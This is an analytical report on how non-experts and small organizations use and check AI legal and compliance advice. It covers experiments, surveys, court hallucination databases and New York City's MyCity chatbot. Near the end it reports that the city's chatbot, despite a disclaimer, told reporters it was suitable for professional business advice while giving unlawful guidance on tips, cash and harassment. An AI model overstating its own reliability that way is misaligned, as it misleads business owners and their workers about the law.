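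In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz attributes the result to better understanding. The advantage in the later memo disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of each student's summary. But students had their summaries beside them while they wrote that memo, so those with better summaries had better notes to work from, whether or not they understood the rule better. Controlling for summary quality can't separate the effect of understanding from the effect of having good notes. For an owner, good notes may be enough, as long as they are correct.

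The students also used AI in a way few owners would. The researchers gave them the right sources and told them to read the sources themselves, check the model's summary against them, and ask follow-up questions. Schwarcz argues that lawyers' training in probing ambiguous answers prepares them almost ideally for using AI, and is wary of letting even first-year law students rely on it too soon. By that reasoning, the carry-over should be smaller for someone who has no legal training and doesn't read the sources.

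A study outside law, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), got a less encouraging result. People solved logic puzzles in three phases, with AI available only in the second. In the third phase, those who had asked for AI help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. People who ask for help may well be weaker to begin with, so this raw gap may overstate any harm. Still, it shows that someone's speed with a tool can be a poor guide to their speed without it.

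In the last stage of the Minnesota trial, everyone used Gemini to revise their memo. Students with weak drafts often improved them, while some with strong drafts made them worse. Schwarcz suspects that fatigue and the 20-minute limit led good writers to accept changes that blurred their meaning. Some of this pattern would appear even if Gemini had no effect, because a memo that got a lucky first grade will tend to score lower the second time, and an unlucky one higher. Since nobody revised without AI, the trial can't show how much of the change Gemini caused.

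### A court with four minutes for each case

In the experiment most relevant to under-resourced organizations, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant for the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). A default judgment is a ruling for the claimant when the other side doesn't respond. Each year the court's staff receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments from debt collectors. A staff attorney has about four minutes to check more than a dozen statutory requirements in a file that averages 55 pages. Only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases respond, so usually nobody is in court to point out a mistake, and the debtor bears the loss.

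The researchers worked with judges and court attorneys to write detailed guidelines, and law students applied them to 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. At least 4% of the cases had major defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed after the legal deadline. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment.

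To assess the court's own record more fairly, the researchers sampled creditors' requests for judgment regardless of outcome. The court rejected none of the 92 requests, although six had major defects. (The paper elsewhere gives the sample size as 96.) At the court's caseload, that error rate suggests well over a thousand wrongful judgments a year. The baseline for an assistant here is therefore a very hurried check, not the careful review that the law assumes.

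The assistant runs on GPT-4.1, now an old model. For each requirement, it retrieves the most relevant pages and copies out the quotes and tables that seem to matter. The software discards any quote that it can't find in the original file. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and explains why, citing the remaining quotes. Users can click on a citation to see the passage highlighted on its page. This procedure should prevent invented quotes, but the model can still misread a real one.

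Sixty-six law students tested it in a four-hour session that began with 80 minutes of training. A court attorney who specializes in these reviews helped design the training, which included practice cases, and students kept printed reference sheets. The researchers then randomly split the students into two groups. Everyone had the same on-screen checklist and up to ten minutes per case, but only one group saw the assistant's recommendations and quotes.

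The students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. The paper's headline figure of 6.0% is the same accuracy gain in relative terms.

| Share of decisions correct | Student alone | Assistant alone | Student with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and legal deadline | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
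| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The accuracy gains were statistically significant only for the first three requirements. Each of these involves searching many pages for a particular fact, which is slow to find but quick to confirm once a quote is on the screen. Checking the chain of ownership takes more reasoning, because the reader has to follow the debt from one buyer to the next, and the gain there could be due to chance.

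On average across the seven requirements, the assistant alone was right 92.7% of the time and students using it 93.7%. The one-point difference may also be due to chance, but these students did no worse than the tool, unlike the recruiters who lost accuracy by overruling theirs. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, compared with 46% in the German experiment on illegal posts.

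The students caught more than half of the assistant's errors, but the earlier formula for wrong outcomes implies that they also rejected at least 3% of its correct recommendations. The assistant was wrong on about 7.3 of every 100 decisions, so the students let through fewer than 3.7 errors per 100. They made about 6.3 wrong decisions per 100 in total, and the rest must have come from rejecting correct recommendations. Some over-reliance also persisted. For most requirements, students accepted a few wrong recommendations on points that an unaided student had judged correctly, though the benefit from correct recommendations was larger.

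The average confidence rating of students using the assistant rose by only 2.2 points out of 100, which could be chance and is about what their gain in accuracy would justify. This is more encouraging than the result for the reading aid for Chinese judgments, whose users felt they understood more but didn't reliably score higher.

### Training, checklists and cited quotes as safeguards

An organization that wants similar results might try to copy the training, the checklist and the quotes along with the assistant. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed, because both groups had the training and the checklist, and the assistant's recommendations always came with quotes.

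The court's own record gives a rough idea of what the checklist and extra time may have added. The table shows how often each group correctly handled the most serious defects, which should have prevented a judgment.

| | Defective cases rejected | Sound cases wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Court, sampled requests | 0 of 6 | None |
| Students without the assistant | 8 of 11 | 18% |
| Students with the assistant | 9 of 11 | 9% |

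Students without AI caught most of the serious defects, and the assistant helped catch only one more. Unlike the students, the court's attorneys had no standardized checklist, and they had less than half as much time per case. The comparison is loose because the cases differed, the students knew they were being tested, and they were far more willing than the court to reject a sound case. Even so, going by these results, a checklist and enough time to go through it may do more to catch serious errors than AI does. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist alone may have raised accuracy.

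A checklist is especially useful for preventing omissions, because an empty box beside "sworn declaration" is hard to miss. The California owner would have benefited from a one-page list of the state and federal leave laws with a box to tick for each. But somebody qualified has to write such a list and keep it up to date, since one based on the 2017 pamphlet would have led the owner to the wrong answer. In Los Angeles, legal academics and court staff did this work, and the paper warns that building rules into software makes them harder to change.

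Cited quotes help most when the file contains everything relevant. Worledge and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong recommendations, while explanations that helped people check the recommendations against evidence could reduce this. In a debt case, a reader can check whether the file contains the date of the last payment. The material relevant to a compliance question rarely has such clear limits, and in the California example the rule that mattered was in a different law.

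Quotes also support "satisfied" better than "not satisfied". A quote can show that a document contains the debtor's address, but if the answer is that the address is missing, no quote can show this and the user has to trust the search or repeat it. Many compliance answers, such as "no licence is required" or "no exemption applies", are hard to check for the same reason.

Eighty minutes of training is reasonable for a clerk who will review hundreds of similar cases. An owner can't spend that long on every law that might apply to the firm, but the training could make sense for a monthly task such as payroll. The trial also doesn't show whether the benefit lasts. Users could become careless after weeks with a tool that is usually right, or they could learn where it tends to fail. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court, whose staff have the experience the students lacked.

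### What happened to people running real businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) measured effects on participants' businesses, whereas the legal trials ended once researchers had marked a piece of work. The study tested AI-generated business advice in a randomized trial of 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya and tracked their revenues and profits. These entrepreneurs resemble the owners of under-resourced firms much more closely than law students do.

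Otis and colleagues found that entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well improved their performance by just over 15% with an AI assistant, while those with weaker businesses did about 8% worse. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but their results differed because of which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out.

These figures come from comparisons within subgroups, which are less reliable than a trial's overall result, and the assistant was an early one. Business advice also differs from legal advice, because whether a shop should cut its prices may have no correct answer, unlike the question of how many employees bring a firm under a leave law. A better model could make fewer bad suggestions without helping an owner choose the suggestion that suits the business.

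The contrast with the law students may come from how much judgment the tool leaves to the user. A tool can write most of a contract, so a weak student who hands in its draft gets most of the benefit, but it can't run a shop. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds the same division across many experiments, with less skilled people tending to gain most on well-defined tasks and more skilled people tending to gain more as tasks become complex and open-ended. Compliance involves both kinds of task. Looking up the size threshold in a named law is well defined, while deciding which of a firm's practices are a legal problem, and which to fix first, is open-ended. A weak user may therefore gain a lot from AI help with the first kind of question, but gain little or even end up worse off with the second.

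Legal aid staff fall between students and business owners, since they know the law but have too little time and money for their caseloads. In *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2024) gave American legal aid workers access to AI tools and gave some of them extra support. The study relied largely on participants' own accounts of their experience. These accounts are useful evidence of whether busy professionals find a tool worth using, but they omit any errors the participants didn't notice.

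### How novices can gain most and catch least

The findings that novices gain most and that they catch the fewest errors are compatible because they concern different quantities. A person's gain is the number of mistakes they make without the tool minus the number they make with it.

In the earlier example, the assistant was wrong on 15 of 100 questions. Suppose that the paid adviser also starts using it and catches 80% of its errors, and that nobody rejects a right answer.

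| | Owner | Adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without the assistant, per 100 | 30 | 5 |
| Share of the assistant's errors caught | 20% | 80% |
| Wrong with the assistant, per 100 | 12 | 3 |
| Mistakes avoided | 18 | 2 |

The owner avoids nine times as many mistakes as the adviser but also misses four times as many of the assistant's errors. The adviser gains little from the assistant and could do worse with it. If fatigue cut the adviser's detection rate to 60%, the adviser would end up with six wrong answers, compared with five without the assistant. The same thing could have happened to the strong writers who revised their memos in a hurry.

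Weak users can gain in this way without learning anything. The review of AI and jobs describes an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which access to ChatGPT halved the initial inequality in performance among professionals on short writing tasks. Most of those with access submitted its text with little or no editing. People who paste the same text end up at about the same level, so those who started lowest improve the most.

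The same mechanism harms weaker users when the tool performs worse than they do. The review also covers an experiment by Kim and Moon, who gave Korean undergraduates ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. Scores on a mathematics task fell, and students with weaker skills lost most because they couldn't tell plausible wrong answers from right ones. Current models are much better at mathematics, so this loss would be unlikely today. But the students' inability to judge the answers came from their own weak skills, so it would matter again on any question that a current tool gets wrong.

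Average quality can also rise while the chance of a serious loss stays the same or grows. In a hypothetical example, an owner writes a ten-part staff handbook and a lawyer scores each part out of ten. Working alone, the owner scores six on every part. The writing is clumsy, but because the owner is unsure of the rules, the handbook promises slightly more leave than the law requires. With an assistant, the owner scores nine on nine parts but three on the tenth, which denies family leave that state law guarantees. The average rises from 6 to 8.4, but only the second handbook is likely to produce a claim, because the better parts don't compensate an employee who was denied leave.

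The reverse can also happen, and the default-judgment trial has examples of both. On the most serious defects, the assistant raised accuracy from 81% to 90%, or about 18 more correct decisions out of 204. Only one of these stopped a bad case that a student would otherwise have let through. In the others, students no longer rejected sound cases by mistake, which spares creditors and the court some trouble but doesn't protect debtors.

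The opposite happened when students checked whether the amount requested matched the complaint. Accuracy barely rose, from 90% to 91%, but students without the assistant missed seven of the 18 defective requests, while those with it missed only one. This improvement would have helped a debtor facing an inflated demand far more than the larger one above. Neither result is precise because there were so few defective cases, but they show why a buyer should ask how many serious errors a tool's users miss as well as how accurate they are on average.

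Rare errors hardly affect an average grade, but a single one can have serious consequences. Users of o1-preview earned the highest grades despite 11 hallucinations in about 254 pieces of work. One invented case in a court filing can bring a penalty, and legal training doesn't always prevent the mistake. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson count over 1,000 filings with invented citations, from both lawyers and people representing themselves.

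Besides legal knowledge, knowing the limits of one's own judgment can help people use AI well. The review of AI and jobs describes an experiment by Caplin and colleagues in which people used AI to judge whether someone in a photograph was over 21. Less skilled people gained more, but among people of equal skill, those who were better at judging when they were likely to be right gained the most. An owner who knows they can't handle dismissals alone and calls an adviser about them may do better with an assistant than a more knowledgeable owner who trusts their own judgment on everything.

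## How small organizations and laypeople use and check AI advice in practice

Experiments show how people act on an answer a researcher gives them, but their everyday use of AI advice is harder to observe. People without legal training seldom report checking AI advice. However, small firms use AI less than large ones do, and many overworked public defenders hardly use it at all. This evidence only partly supports the common worry that reliance on AI is highest where checking is weakest, as in organizations without a lawyer.

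### How many small firms use AI

In the autumn of 2025, 46% of small American employers used AI and another 15% planned to start within a year, according to Fed Small Business' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026). The US Federal Reserve Banks surveyed 6,525 firms with fewer than 500 employees. The firms weren't a random sample, so the true shares could be somewhat different.

Among the firms that used AI, 83% used it for writing or marketing, 61% for individual productivity and 51% for planning or analysis. The survey doesn't show how many firms asked AI legal, tax or employment questions. These aren't listed among the most common uses, but an owner who asks a chatbot about family leave might well call that planning. Accuracy was the challenge AI users named most often, at 46%, so many owners know that AI makes mistakes, though this doesn't mean they can tell which answers are wrong.

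Most surveys have found that firms with more employees are more likely to use AI, according to the San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (2026). This counts against the claim that AI use is concentrated where expertise is scarcest. But firms that use AI more don't necessarily rely on it more. A large company may ask thousands of legal questions and have its lawyers read the important answers, while the owner of a ten-person firm asks one question and acts on the reply. To test the claim properly, a survey would have to ask firms of every size when they last acted on an AI's legal answer and whether anyone checked it first.

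In the winter of 2025–26, the British law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people across the UK. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233, or 16.3%, had used a chatbot for help with it, according to JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support* reports that use was highest among those aged 18 to 24, at 26%, compared with 10% among those aged 55 to 64. These figures cover people who already knew they had a dispute, whereas a business owner who asks whether a rule applies usually doesn't have one yet.

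### What the advice replaces

Even before chatbots, most small firms got little professional advice. In a 2013 survey for the Legal Services Board, small businesses in England and Wales took only 12% of their legal problems to a solicitor, and more than half handled problems on their own (New Law Journal, *Missed opportunity*, 2013). Two years later, 38% of firms with 10 to 49 staff used solicitors, compared with 4% of one-person firms (Legal Futures, *Lawyers still not cost-effective, small businesses tell biggest ever survey*).

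Because of that difference, a sole trader who asks a chatbot is probably replacing a guess or a web search, while a firm of 30 people is more likely to be replacing a solicitor. The firm also has 30 people who may lose out if the chatbot is wrong. The danger of giving up good advice is therefore probably greater at the larger firm, even though its owner has more money to pay for a check. These surveys and the board's 2021 survey predate ChatGPT, so they show what AI could displace, not what it has displaced.

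Chatbots don't seem to stop individuals from seeking other help. People in the JUSTICE survey who used one were more likely than the others to seek further help from Citizens Advice or a legal advice charity, according to New Law Journal's *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos*. This doesn't rule out the possibility that confident answers give false assurance, because people with serious problems may try everything, and the survey can't show what they would have done without the chatbot. Some also used chatbots alongside professional advice, to check on their own lawyers. Legal Futures reports that one person asked whether it was appropriate for a conveyancer, the professional handling a property sale, to request the mortgage funds without consent.

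Court records suggest that AI has also led people to do legal work they would otherwise have left undone. By mid-2025, people suing without a lawyer in US federal courts were adding 158% more documents to the record in a case's first six months than before AI, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. The researchers who measured this saw no such growth in fields like patent law, where drafting a passable document takes specialized knowledge, and concluded that AI had made it feasible for laypeople to produce simpler documents. The mix of case outcomes has hardly changed, so it isn't clear that the extra paperwork has helped the people who filed it.

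### How Reddit users check what AI tells them

Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, searched six Reddit forums, three about law and three about AI tools, for first-person accounts of using AI on a real legal matter. They found 153 accounts from January 2023 to January 2026, and ChatGPT appeared in 90% of them. Debt and consumer disputes were the most common subject, but 15% of the accounts were about employment.

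| What users reported doing | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Checking independently (another model, a legal source or a professional) | 17.3% |
| Comparing several models | 9.8% |
| Asking Reddit before acting or deciding on a next step | 19.6% |

At least 63% of users mentioned neither independent checking nor asking Reddit, and the share is higher if any account mentioned both. The true share who didn't check is surely lower, because people telling a story about a landlord may not mention that they looked up the statute. Owens and colleagues therefore treat their figure for independent checking as a minimum.

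The quality of the checks is also a concern, because this study counts comparing models as an independent check, and such comparisons make up more than half of those reported. Only about a dozen of the 153 users mentioned a legal source or a professional without also mentioning a comparison of models. One user described making the models "argue with each other", which can expose a mistake that only one of them makes, but not the many errors that models share.

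Reddit users got very different responses depending on where they posted. In the legal forums, 66% of human replies discussed the substance of the problem, compared with 11% in the technology forums. But only about 270 of the nearly 5,000 human replies came from the legal forums. In the technology forums, supportive replies outnumbered sceptical ones, and many people asked whether the story was genuine instead of whether the advice was right. Someone who posts a chatbot's answer in a technology forum may be encouraged by strangers who know no more law than they do.

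Owens and colleagues argue that people act on AI advice largely because it looks like a lawyer's work and sounds reassuring. That appearance can help in a dispute. One user's landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a formal letter that cited the law. Users drafted documents with AI in 77% of the accounts, and several thought the professional format made the other side take them seriously. But good writing doesn't make a compliance decision lawful, such as an unlawful refusal of family leave. An owner who has won a few disputes with AI letters may still come to trust the same tool on compliance.

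Users mostly reported successes. The paper puts the ratio of favourable to adverse outcomes at roughly 20 to 1, though its breakdown by type of opponent implies about 53 to 5. Either ratio is a poor guide to how well the advice works, because people like to post about winning, and someone who unknowingly gave up a good claim would not report a loss. The breakdown by opponent is more informative. Users reported a favourable outcome in 50% of disputes with another person who had no lawyer, and in 26% of disputes with a person who had one. These shares come from only 18 and 31 accounts, and disputes that involve lawyers are probably harder. Still, the pattern is consistent with weak AI arguments succeeding mainly when nobody competent reads them.

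### Questions that leave out the facts

Logs of real questions don't depend on which stories people choose to tell. Frank Bold, a Czech group that includes a law firm and a non-profit advice centre, let the public put legal questions to GPT-4 between May and July 2023. The software retrieved passages from Frank Bold's articles, and later from legislation, before it answered. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (Kuk and Harasta, 2025) analysed 3,847 questions from 1,252 users.

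About 70% of the questions contained no facts about the user's situation, and about 35% asked for advice. Half were no longer than 117 characters, about the length of one sentence. Only 129 questions, or 3%, described a situation, asked for advice and left the form of the answer open, as a client might with a lawyer. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the questions and didn't check the results, so the percentages are approximate.

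Some questions, such as what an easement is, can be answered without knowing the asker's situation. But an owner who asks about family leave without naming a state can get only the general rule in a single reply, and the experiment with Chinese students suggests that laypeople often leave out such decisive facts. The Czech service answered each question once and allowed no follow-up, so it couldn't ask for missing facts. Current chatbots allow follow-up, so people may now supply more facts over the course of a conversation.

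The service warned users to verify answers before trusting them, ideally with an experienced lawyer. The logs don't record whether anyone did. Fifty-five percent of users asked only one question, which could mean that they were satisfied, gave up or took the answer to a lawyer. Kuk and Harasta draw no conclusion about over-reliance.

They did find that some users who described their situation gave far more personal detail than a human lawyer would probably have needed, apparently for fear of leaving out something essential. A business owner who pastes an employee's medical letter into a chatbot to ask about leave, for example, may create a data protection problem.

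### Experts with too little time

People who lack time and money do not necessarily rely on AI. Public defenders represent defendants too poor to hire a lawyer, and some have as many as 1,000 clients. Yet ten of the 17 people interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* had never used AI professionally, and all 17 said that a human must verify its output.

Most of their reasons don't apply to the owner of a small firm. Some offices allow only approved products, and prosecutors may share sensitive evidence on condition that nobody submits it to an AI system. All the participants worried about client confidentiality. Nine also found the tools' output unhelpful or unreliable, a problem that takes expertise to notice. One asked a tool when a judge can order a mistrial because of something that happens after a trial. The tool returned a real case with a mistrial in its history, but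 the decision concerned a later trial in which that question never came up. A layperson who searched for the case would have found it and might have considered the answer confirmed.

Lack of money affected checking as well as use. One lawyer who takes public defence cases without office support couldn't afford Westlaw, a leading legal database, and relied on a free one that came with state bar membership. The lawyer asked ChatGPT for a provision of Washington State law, got a wrong answer, and reached the right one fairly quickly by "babysitting" the tool. A person with no legal training would probably have accepted the first answer.

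These interviews are weak evidence about public defenders in general. The researchers contacted more than 150 lawyers directly and advertised widely, but few responded, and six of the participants are now law professors. What participants say about verification may also differ from what they do on a busy day, and one expected lawyers short of time to take AI output at face value. Still, the interviews suggest that professional rules and the ability to recognize a bad answer can limit how much lawyers rely on AI, even when they have very little time. An under-resourced firm is just as short of time but has neither those rules nor that ability.

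### Invented citations in court

Court filings provide the largest public record of AI errors that users missed. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some cases in which AI use was only alleged. The database contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

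People without lawyers account for most of the cases, both in this database and in a separate British collection.

| Collection | Without a lawyer | Lawyers | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin's US cases, October 2025 | 58% | 42% | |
| Charlotin's US cases, June 2026 | about 60% | about 40% | |
| UK collection, October 2026 | 64% | 18% | 18% |

The first row comes from Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, which found 160 US cases involving people without lawyers and 114 involving lawyers or their staff. The second comes from UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The British figures come from barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). His count of people without lawyers includes companies without one and lawyers who represent themselves. He also includes suspected and disputed cases.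 About a quarter of his entries come from employment tribunals, which decide claims like those that can follow a refusal of leave.

Pfefferkorn also looked up the size of the law firms in her 114 cases. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 65 were solo practices and 51 had two to 25 lawyers, which together made up 90% of the total. Only 11 firms were larger.

### Whether small firms are over-represented

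Firms with up to 25 lawyers account for 90% of the cases in the database, but whether this suggests they are more careless with AI depends on what share of the lawyers who file documents in court work at these firms. Pfefferkorn says only that small and solo practices dominate the American legal profession. If the share is 90%, lawyers at these firms are no more likely than others to appear in the database. If it is 75%, they are three times as likely to appear, because the other 25% of lawyers account for only 10% of the cases.

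Comparing firms instead of lawyers could reverse the conclusion, because nearly all law firms are small and small firms may well make up less than their share of the list. But that comparison counts a firm with 1,000 lawyers the same as a solo practice, even though the larger firm has far more chances to file an invented citation. The best comparison would use the number of AI-assisted filings from each kind of firm. The database doesn't contain that number, so the 90% figure is weak evidence that small firms check less.

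The figures for people without lawyers have the same problem. These people probably submit far fewer than 60% of all court documents, so they seem to be over-represented. But they may use AI more often than lawyers, in which case some of the difference comes from heavier use rather than poor checking. Lee warns that the shares in the British collection don't establish how error-prone different groups are.

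Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, filed in two California counties in 2026, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. *The New Pro Se* (2026) estimates that about 14% of US federal complaints filed by people without lawyers since the arrival of generative AI were drafted with AI. This estimate excludes standard forms and corrects for the detector's false positives on older complaints.

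Those complaints came disproportionately from people filing for the first time. This is some of the best support for the claim that people rely on AI more when they are less able to check it, because first-time filers have the least experience to draw on when checking a draft. The flagged complaints also contained more citations, and so evidently looked more like legal work, but they were more likely to be dismissed. AI may not have caused the dismissals, since it also lets people file weak claims they would once have dropped.

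### Errors that nobody looks for

At least two readers, the opponent and the judge, have a reason to look for mistakes in a court filing, but perhaps nobody has a reason to look for them in a firm's decision to refuse leave. Suppose AI leads 1,000 litigants to cite an invented case and 1,000 firms to refuse leave unlawfully. If half of the bad citations and 1% of the bad refusals are exposed, the public record will contain 500 court errors and ten compliance errors. The number of published errors is therefore poor evidence that compliance assistants are safe or that AI advice is especially bad in court.

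Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. Robert reports that the quarterly count has also fallen during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, which Charlotin attributes largely to better AI models. Since AI use has almost certainly grown over the same period, the number of invented citations per AI-assisted filing has probably fallen faster than the quarterly count.

The kind of error matters as much as the number. Anyone with access to a legal database can discover that a case doesn't exist. In a copy of Charlotin's list from spring 2026, 42 of the 50 most recent entries involve fabricated material and only two involve outdated law. The entries classify errors as fabricated, misquoted, misrepresented or outdated, and none records an omission, the most common error in the tests on the EU AI Act. The count could fall while the number of omissions stayed the same. Bloomberg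 Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026), an opinion piece, describes filings in which every citation is real but nobody has properly analysed the case. Such filings would rarely appear on Charlotin's list.

The people whom courts penalize over AI errors aren't typical users. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* that many of the self-represented litigants fined over such errors were also vexatious, meaning that they bring baseless or repeated claims. Their behaviour is weak evidence of how a business owner who asks one question in good faith would use AI advice.

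*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. It conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. They were especially common in papers by small and early-career teams, and peer review and preprint screening caught only a fraction of them. This supports the claim better than the court data do, because the audit checked every paper the same way, whether or not anyone had complained. But it doesn't show whether small teams check less carefully or use AI more, and scientists adding references to a paper are very different from business owners asking about leave.

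The Los Angeles study of default judgments, which sampled debt collectors' requests regardless of outcome, shows how much such an audit can reveal in law. A similar audit of compliance would take a random sample of small firms, collect the answers AI had given them and have a lawyer assess both the answers and what the firms did next. It should include firms that didn't use AI, to show whether those that asked a chatbot broke the law more or less often.

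## Case reports of deployed services, from New York City's chatbot to Delve

Without such an audit, the best accounts of how compliance tools fail are about services that journalists or customers have examined closely. New York City's chatbot for business owners gave wrong answers about the law, and reporters published many of them. Delve, a startup that sells security and privacy certification to young companies, faces anonymous allegations of fraud, which it denies. The New York case is clearly one of AI error, but AI may have had little to do with whatever went wrong at Delve.

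### New York City's chatbot

The city launched the chatbot in October 2023 as part of MyCity, its online portal. In *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (2023), the NYC Mayor's Office promised business owners "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 official web pages and articles, including on compliance and how to avoid fines. In the same announcement, Andrew Rigie, who heads a restaurant trade group, complained that restaurants have to deal with multiple agencies, each with its own permits, requirements and information pages.

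Microsoft, whose AI service powered the chatbot, said the aim was to base answers on the city's official documentation. The design was sensible in theory, because the city enforces many of the rules.

In March 2024, two non-profit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, reported that New York City's chatbot got basic points of labour, housing and consumer law wrong. The Markup's follow-up, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It’s Encouraging Illegal*, repeats the main examples. Quartz quotes the answer on rental assistance, and *New York City’s AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the* (Offenhartz, 2024) describes further errors from a test a few days later. The last column below is a judgement about what might have made an ordinary owner suspicious, since nobody tested that.

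| Chatbot's answer | Actual rule | Likely warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Employers may take a cut of workers' tips | They may not | Little, because a similar-sounding rule exists |
| Shops may refuse cash | A 2020 city law forbids it | Little, especially for owners who remember the old rule |
| Landlords don't have to accept tenants on rental assistance | Refusing them has been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions | Little, unless the landlord knows of the ban |
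| Businesses don't have to compost | City rules require it | The city's own publicity about waste |
| Employers may fire a worker who complains of sexual harassment | They may not | General knowledge of workplace law |

In its most widely shared answer, the chatbot said a restaurant could serve cheese that a rodent had nibbled, and recommended assessing the damage and informing customers. That answer was probably the least dangerous, because hardly any restaurant owner would act on it. An owner could easily have followed the duller answers about tips and cash for years.

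### How a true rule leads to a false answer about tips

An employer in New York may not keep any part of a worker's tips. But restaurants may take what the law calls a tip credit, which means paying a lower cash wage and counting some of the tips towards the minimum wage. Under the state's rates for 2024, a restaurant in the city could pay a waiter $10.65 an hour and count $5.35 of tips towards the $16 minimum. The chatbot's error was probably a near miss that grew out of this rule. The reasoning is easy to reconstruct:

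1. A restaurant may count some of a waiter's tips towards the minimum wage. This is true.
2. The restaurant therefore pays up to $5.35 an hour less because the waiter receives tips. This is also true.
3. The restaurant may therefore take a cut of the tips. This is false, because the credit lowers only the wage the restaurant pays. All of the tips still belong to the waiter.

The last step is tempting because lawfully "taking a tip credit" sounds very much like taking tips. An owner who looked up the credit would find an official page confirming that it exists, and might think this confirmed the answer.

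The mistake wouldn't show up in payroll figures either. Suppose a waiter works eight hours and receives $100 in tips. The cash wage is $85.20, so the waiter should earn $185.20. If the owner keeps $20 of the tips, the waiter still gets $165.20, well above the $128 minimum wage for eight hours. An owner who checks only that everyone earns at least the minimum will find nothing wrong. If nobody complains, the owner will have kept $4,000 of the waiter's tips after 200 such shifts.

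When a tenants' lawyer asked the chatbot whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if a landlord doesn't make repairs, it answered no. The Markup then asked it the same question twice, in the same words, and got drastically different responses from the one the lawyer had received. The city may have been changing the chatbot that week, so this doesn't show that it was always so unstable. But a changed answer is a warning sign that an owner can notice without legal knowledge, though only by asking more than once.

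### Disclaimers, a narrower scope and removal

The chatbot had always carried a warning that it might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased" content. After the first report, the city described it more prominently as a beta product. It also told users to double-check answers through the links provided and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. But when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes.

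A disclaimer may affect the city's legal position, but it doesn't help an owner much in deciding which answers to believe, because it applies equally to right and wrong ones. In the earlier worked example, an owner who caught 20% of the tool's errors and rejected no right answers ended up with 12 wrong outcomes per 100 questions. If a warning made that owner catch 30% of the errors but also reject 5% of the right answers, the total would rise to 14.75. A warning placed only on the answers most likely to be wrong would do better, but the operator would first have to identify them.

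Users who followed the new text exactly would have read the linked pages every time. The chatbot would then have been a search engine that summarized its results, which would still have helped an owner who didn't know which agency to ask. But it would no longer have saved much of the time the city had advertised, and the check would have worked only if the links led to the right rule.

The city also improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses to* (2026). By early 2026, users had to accept the chatbot's limitations before asking anything.

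Refusing to answer can reduce errors, but only on topics where the chatbot's answers would leave the owner with more errors than working alone. Take 20 questions on one subject, and assume again that an owner alone gets 30% wrong, or six. If the chatbot gets ten wrong and the owner catches two of those errors, eight remain, so a refusal would lower the total to six. On a subject where the chatbot gets only two wrong, a refusal would raise the total from about two to six. A refusal also has a benefit not counted here, because the owner knows that the question is still open and may call the agency.

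Experts told Offenhartz that other cities had typically started with narrower services. Los Angeles's chief information officer said that the city's chatbots didn't use large language models and that staff closely curated their content. Such a chatbot can still give outdated information, but it can't generate a false statement by combining two true ones about tips.

The New York chatbot stayed online for about 22 months after the first report. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, called it "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible budget cut. It cost around half a million dollars. A member of Mamdani's transition team had seen the reporting. On 4 February 2026, The Markup reported that the city had taken the chatbot down, with a note that its beta test had ended.

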